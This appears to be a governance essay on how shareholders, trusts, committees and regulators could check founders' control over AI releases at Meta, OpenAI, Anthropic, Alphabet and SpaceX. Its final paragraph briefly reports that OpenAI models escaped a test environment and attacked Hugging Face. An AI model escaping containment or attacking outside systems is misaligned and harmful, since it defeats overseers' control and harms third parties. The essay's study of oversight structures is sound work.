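Facebook also had to add a rule to its charter requiring two-thirds of all shareholder votes to remove a privacy committee member from the board for good-faith work on the committee. The same majority is required if shareholders give another reason to get around the rule. Zuckerberg controls less than two-thirds, as the FTC (2019) pointed out. With 58% to 61% of the votes, he would need roughly 15% to 21% of everyone else's votes.

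The rule works because it counts all outstanding shares, including those whose owners do not vote. At Meta's 2026 annual meeting, Class B shares carried 69% of the votes counted on the equal-vote proposal. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of those shares, so if the rule had required only two-thirds of the votes cast, he could probably have met it alone.

The rule has a large gap, because it covers removal but not re-election. All of Meta's directors stand for election every year, so a privacy committee member who angers Zuckerberg may have less than a year left on the board. Zuckerberg could also use his votes to change the nominating committee, whose members are protected only if they also sit on the privacy committee. Once he had replaced enough directors, the new board could appoint a new nominating committee, which could decline to renominate the privacy committee's members or recommend taking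 them off the committee while they stayed on the board. The charter rule might not prevent that second step, because it is part of an article on directors' terms and removal from the board, though the FTC could argue that Meta was evading the order.

Zuckerberg can therefore indirectly influence appointments, but he cannot remove a member between elections for doing the committee's work. He also cannot abolish the committee while the order lasts. The order bars Meta from changing the removal rule and runs for 20 years, until about 2040. A new government complaint alleging a violation would generally restart the 20 years.

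The committee also gets better information than Meta promises its directors in its AI framework. Management must brief the committee every quarter on the privacy programme and on newly discovered risks. An outside assessor reviews the programme every two years and meets the committee each quarter, partly without management present. The assessor must not rely mainly on management's assertions, and Meta cannot appoint or remove the assessor without the committee's approval. Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the programme complies with the order, which makes it harder for him to claim ignorance later.

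There is little public evidence of how well the committee has worked, partly because the assessor's reports go to the FTC. In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the order and proposed tightening it, which Meta opposed. Although the accusation is not a finding, it suggests that the FTC did not think the committee was enough.

In 2025 Meta reorganised its board committees and created an audit and privacy committee, which presumably now does the work the order requires. It also oversees the company's accounts, product compliance and use of data for AI. The FTC had described a committee with privacy as its "sole focus", although the order allowed Facebook to adapt an existing committee. Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee that handles nominations, joined the audit and privacy committee in May 2026. The removal rule probably now protects her as well, but only for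 her work on privacy.

A similar committee could oversee AI releases, but it would need the right to stop them. The order lets the privacy committee question managers and help choose the assessor, but gives it no explicit veto over products. A safety committee's right to stop a release would have to be in Meta's charter. Otherwise Zuckerberg could replace directors outside the committee, and the new board could remove the right by an ordinary resolution.

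With that change, the removal rule could delay a release for much longer than the 20-day notice period for written consents. In the worked example of a three-month halt, a controller who wanted the release reduced the chance that a reversal would bind to 3.5%. If protected members had a 95% chance of keeping their seats for those three months, instead of 30%, that chance would rise to 11%. If their security also doubled their willingness to act, from 0.2 to 0.4, it would reach 22%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a committee can be useful without permanent seats if its members keep them long enough to finish the tests.

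Zuckerberg accepted the removal rule as part of a settlement with the government. If an AI developer misled the public about its safety tests, the FTC or a state attorney general might be able to seek a similar rule. But they could do so only after the company had done something wrong, which may be too late if the model is dangerous.

### OpenAI's nonprofit

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has the sole power to appoint OpenAI's directors and can also remove them, according to Not For Private Gain. Altman can't replace a director by buying shares or winning over investors.

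The 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also require OpenAI's directors to consider only its mission in safety and security decisions. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors may not weigh shareholders' profits, so in the earlier example they could not justify the risky release by the $20 billion gain to shareholders.

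Critics' main objection is that nearly the same people sit on the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its company. In September 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only nonprofit director who was not also a company director. Bret Taylor chaired both boards. If the company's directors approved a dangerous model, most of the people who could remove them would be those same directors. Two recent appointees to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

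The agreements require directors who sit on both boards to attend annual training on their duties to each. They also required the nonprofit to have a second director who sits only on its board by late October 2026. The OpenAI Foundation appears to have met this requirement by appointing Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government, so he can judge technical evidence for himself. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, which gives the committee a second member without a seat there, but most of the overlap remains.

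The nonprofit was also in control in November 2023, when its board briefly dismissed Altman. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats after he returned. A legal structure that a founder's votes cannot undo may still fail if the company cannot function without people loyal to the founder.

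OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public, which raises the question of whether anyone could abolish the nonprofit's powers. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit will still appoint the directors after the sale and that the safety committee will keep its contractual rights. The attorneys general could object to a change that broke their agreements with OpenAI. Meta's and SpaceX's founders have made no comparable agreements about AI safety.

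### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a closer comparison with Meta because its founders also have a majority of the general shareholder votes. But a Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, elects and removes a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed in October 2026, describes this as how the company would be governed once it had sold shares to the public.

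The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this independence should let them weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. At the time of the October filing, the four trustees were the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation.

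The trust's power comes from a single Class T share. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Issuing more shares cannot dilute this percentage (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The founders' share expires once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

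No single founder can therefore appoint or remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, and neither can all seven together under the ordinary voting rules. However, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to rely on the directors they had chosen, or replace those directors.

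Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust elected both. But Anthropic also put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominations committee, which it can do because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company.

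The trust can lose its board majority if one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, describes the board shortly before the offering. The trust could elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been vacant since May. Its three directors could at most tie the other three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. If the trust's directors had all voted to stop a release and the other three had opposed them, Amodei could have let it go ahead. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

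It is harder to establish whether anyone can abolish the power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) said the original design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust, with the required majority increasing over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could do this without the trustees' consent. In October 2026, loops found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

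Under the offering, Anthropic employees who are not co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few specified matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On this reading, outside investors cannot pressure the trustees by threatening to abolish their powers, but the founders could if the staff supported them. Needing that support is a real obstacle for the founders, whereas Zuckerberg does not need his employees' votes for anything. But OpenAI's staff rallied behind their chief executive within days in 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same in a dispute with the trust.

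The trust also did not stop Anthropic from giving up its most demanding safety promise. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the company's first safety framework, from September 2023, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models become more dangerous than its safeguards can handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Mowshowitz takes the October filing to mean that Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company but will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too.

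This is an imperfect test of the trust, because Narasimhan joined the board only in April 2026 and there is no public record of whether the trustees opposed the change. They may have agreed that pausing alone would let less careful developers get ahead. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. People protected from a founder's votes can disagree with him, but they won't necessarily be more cautious than he is.

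### DeepMind's attempt at independence

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended years of talks with the leaders of DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, who wanted a separate legal structure that would make the lab more independent. One idea was a structure that nonprofit groups use. DeepMind's founders had argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work.

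DeepMind's attempt to reduce Google's control failed because it needed Google's consent. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and was funding its losses, and it presumably saw little reason to give up control of expensive research that it hoped to use in its products. The ethics board that DeepMind's staff heard about would not have been an independent check even at the start, since most of its members worked for Google.

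DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse it. Ben & Jerry's used the same leverage to secure an independent board when Unilever bought it in 2000. That board later clashed with Unilever, most famously over ice cream sales in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. A critic of the arrangement told Fortune that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed".

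An AI safety committee could also make serious mistakes, such as blocking a harmless model for months or approving a dangerous one that the founder wanted to stop. The usual remedy for bad directors is to remove them, so a company that takes that power from the founder should give it to someone else, such as outside shareholders or a court.

### Options for Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

None of the three companies has a protected body with authority over AI releases. The table lists four ways to create a stronger check. It lists evaluators and regulators separately because creating each check requires different people's consent.

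| Option | Who would have to agree | Could the controller block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety directors elected by other shareholders | The board and a majority of votes, to change the charter | Yes |
| Protection from removal | The board and a majority of votes, to change the charter | Yes, though a regulator may have leverage |
| Sunset clause | The board and a majority of votes, or whoever sets the rules for listed companies | Yes, unless the rule comes from outside |
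| Outside evaluator under contract | Management or the board | Yes |
| Regulator that can stop a release | Legislators | No |

For Alphabet, the controller in this table means Page and Brin acting together. The first three options require a charter change, which founders with a majority of the votes can defeat, as they have defeated the equal-vote proposals. A founder might still agree to one to settle a lawsuit, recruit researchers who care about safety or persuade a government not to impose something stricter.

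**Safety directors elected by other shareholders.** Meta, for example, could let its Class A shareholders elect two directors and exclude any shares Zuckerberg owns from the vote. He could not choose these directors or remove them without cause. Two directors cannot outvote ten, but they could ask for test results, record their objections in the minutes and tell the other directors about a dispute that management had not mentioned.

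Directors chosen by investors could do more if the charter gave them authority over releases. Delaware law allows a charter to give some directors more votes than others, or to assign some of the board's powers to particular people. These directors would still answer to investors, who gave the 2026 AI proposals little support and may not choose people with a strong interest in safety. The charter could require relevant expertise, but somebody would have to judge whether a candidate had it.

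**Protection from removal.** The threshold in Meta's privacy rule would not suit every company. If a controller has a fraction *v* of the votes and removal takes a fraction *q*, the controller needs the support of

(*q* − *v*)/(1 − *v*)

of everyone else's votes. The result is zero or less if the controller can reach the threshold alone.

| | Controller's votes | Support needed from others at two-thirds | Support needed from others at 90% |
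|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 58% to 61% | 15% to 21% | 74% to 76% |
| Alphabet, with both founders | 52.7% | 30% | 79% |
| SpaceX | 82.3% | None | 44% |

A two-thirds rule would not protect SpaceX's directors from Musk. The company could instead require a separate majority of the shares Musk does not own, which would work however many votes he had. At any of the three companies, the protection would also have to cover re-election, perhaps through multi-year terms. Delaware law would help keep a higher threshold in place at Meta or Alphabet, because repealing a charter rule that requires a larger vote takes that same larger vote. The founder would have to agree to the rule once but could not later repeal it alone.

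A sunset clause would eventually end the founder's power to appoint and remove directors. Anthropic's founders accepted one that depends on how many of them remain, and the Council of Institutional Investors favours a limit of seven years. A stock exchange or legislature could impose a sunset clause without a founder's consent, though it might exempt companies already listed. The clause would have the same drawbacks as equal voting rights once it took effect, and it would not stop the founder from releasing a model before then.

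**Outside evaluators.** An evaluator who works for another organisation does not depend on the founder for a job, but the company can usually cancel the contract or ignore the findings. Zuckerberg cannot dismiss Meta's privacy assessor on his own, and Meta must give the assessor all relevant information that it has no legal right to withhold. An AI evaluator with the same protections could report directly to the board and the government. To stop a release, the evaluator would also need a contract or law that made the company wait for the evaluator's approval. A founder could refuse to sign such a contract, or let it expire.

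A founder's votes have no effect on a government regulator's staff or legal powers. A regulator would therefore pass all three parts of the test, although a wealthy founder can lobby legislators and may influence the officials who appoint the regulator's leaders. Under Senate Bill 53, California can punish a company for departing from its safety framework, but the company does not need the state's approval to release a model. The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model's availability in Europe or order its withdrawal, though the company could still offer the model elsewhere.

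A regulator also needs to learn about a model in time and have staff who understand the tests. If its authority began only at public release, it could miss dangers during development, such as the OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Inspectors inside the company would learn of such dangers sooner, but legislators would have to give them access to unreleased models and the power to stop a test.
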